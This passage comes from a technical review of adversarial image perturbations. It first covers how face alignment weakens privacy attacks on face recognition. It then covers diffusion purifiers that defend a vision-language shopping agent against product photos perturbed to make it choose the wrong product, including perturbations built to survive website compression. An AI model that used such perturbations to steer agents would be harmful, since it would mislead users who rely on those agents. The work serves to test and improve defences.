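Preprocessing therefore changes both how strong each attack looks and which one looks stronger. The TIP-IM test used a smaller budget than MI-FGSM, but TIP-IM kept its advantage on aligned faces when Parlayıcı and colleagues gave both attacks the same budget.

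Most of the change comes from resampling. Alignment makes the face about 1.28 times larger than shrinking the whole photograph does, so the resizer samples the perturbation at different points. In a separate test that added the steps one at a time, resampling accounted for 26.6 of the 30.9 points that MI-FGSM lost, and cropping for 4.7. Shifting the sampling grid by half an output pixel made the attack lose up to 55.5 points, because the attack's fine-grained pattern had unintentionally come to depend on one grid.

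The aligned test also predicted a commercial system's behaviour much better. MI-FGSM prevented a match for 13.1% of photographs on the Face++ service, compared with 13.0% in the aligned test and 72.0% in the whole-photograph test. Someone who relied on the whole-photograph result would greatly overestimate how well the perturbation protects their privacy. But an attacker can recover most of the lost effect by redesigning MI-FGSM to account for alignment, so alignment is not a dependable defence for the recognition system.

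Parlayıcı and colleagues argue that alignment also removes most of the differences between detectors. They got similar results with MTCNN and RetinaFace. But Croft and colleagues found these two detectors nearly interchangeable even without alignment, so the comparison provides little evidence about detectors that crop very differently.

The appropriate threshold for declaring a match also depends on preprocessing. Ten of the thirteen privacy methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed used the same four thresholds, one for each recognition network. These thresholds are meant to wrongly match 1% of pairs of different people. The actual rate was 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned faces and 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs.

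### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

Earlier tests usually applied purifiers to small images containing one main object. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* applied them to the input of a shopping agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent sees a 960-by-540-pixel page with five product cards and must choose the requested product. The attacker perturbs the photograph on one wrong card to make the agent choose the product on it.

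The perturbation budget was 64/255, eight times the usual 8/255. The changes were visible, but people could still recognise the products. Some perturbations were also designed to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur, since a website may process a seller's photograph before displaying it.

The test simulated a website that shrinks the photograph to half size, compresses it with JPEG and enlarges it again. Smooth perturbations that had not been prepared for this processing fooled the undefended agent on 41 of 60 pages before it was applied and on only 2 afterwards. Those prepared for it fooled the agent on 37 pages before and 31 afterwards.

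The main diffusion purifier, Divide-and-Conquer (DC), works like DiffPure but adds more noise to the regions that the agent's vision network responds to most. The original version shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels. The new version, DC-4, cleans the page in overlapping tiles at full resolution and blends them together. It runs the diffusion model four times on each tile and takes about one second per page, compared with 46 seconds for a 200-step version.

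Working at full resolution greatly reduced the loss of clean accuracy. On shopping pages, DC-4 lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, compared with 16.5 points when the page was shrunk first. For questions about text in photographs, the losses were 4.0 and 35.7 points respectively. The 4.0-point result used a vote over 20 purified copies. Averaging over only four copies gave a loss of 10.8 points, so some of the improvement came from extra computation.

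Purifying only the product photographs lowered clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page, because the agent's choice depends on those photographs.

The next table compares the main defences on shopping pages. The last two columns show accuracy in per cent on 60 attacked pages.

| Preprocessor | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Oblivious attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
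| Gaussian noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion with one noise level | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4 with more noise outside the selected regions | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

The two versions of DC-4 perform almost equally well against an oblivious attacker, but the version with more noise is 23 points more accurate against an adaptive one. It is also 2.3 points less accurate on clean pages. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the extra noise improves overall accuracy once adaptive attacks affect more than about 9% of pages. This threshold is a rough estimate because it is based on only 60 attacked pages.

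The adaptive results for the diffusion purifiers are upper bounds on their robustness. The main attack took 60 steps and averaged over two noise draws per step. On a sample of 20 pages, tripling the steps and adding another attempt lowered accuracy by 15 points for the purifier with one noise level, but by only 2.5 points for DC-4. A stronger attack could therefore change the figures for some purifiers much more than for others.

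Results on classifiers were a poor guide to results on the shopping pages. With DiffCAP, another diffusion purifier, CLIP scored 86.6% on clean images and 80.4% under attack at 4/255 on a set of unusual ImageNet pictures. On the shopping pages, the agent with DiffCAP scored only 30.0% against an oblivious attacker, even though DiffCAP lowered clean accuracy by just one point. The larger attack budget explains some of this difference, but at 8/255 on the photographs with text, DiffCAP still kept only 60.6%, compared with 87.6% for DC-4.
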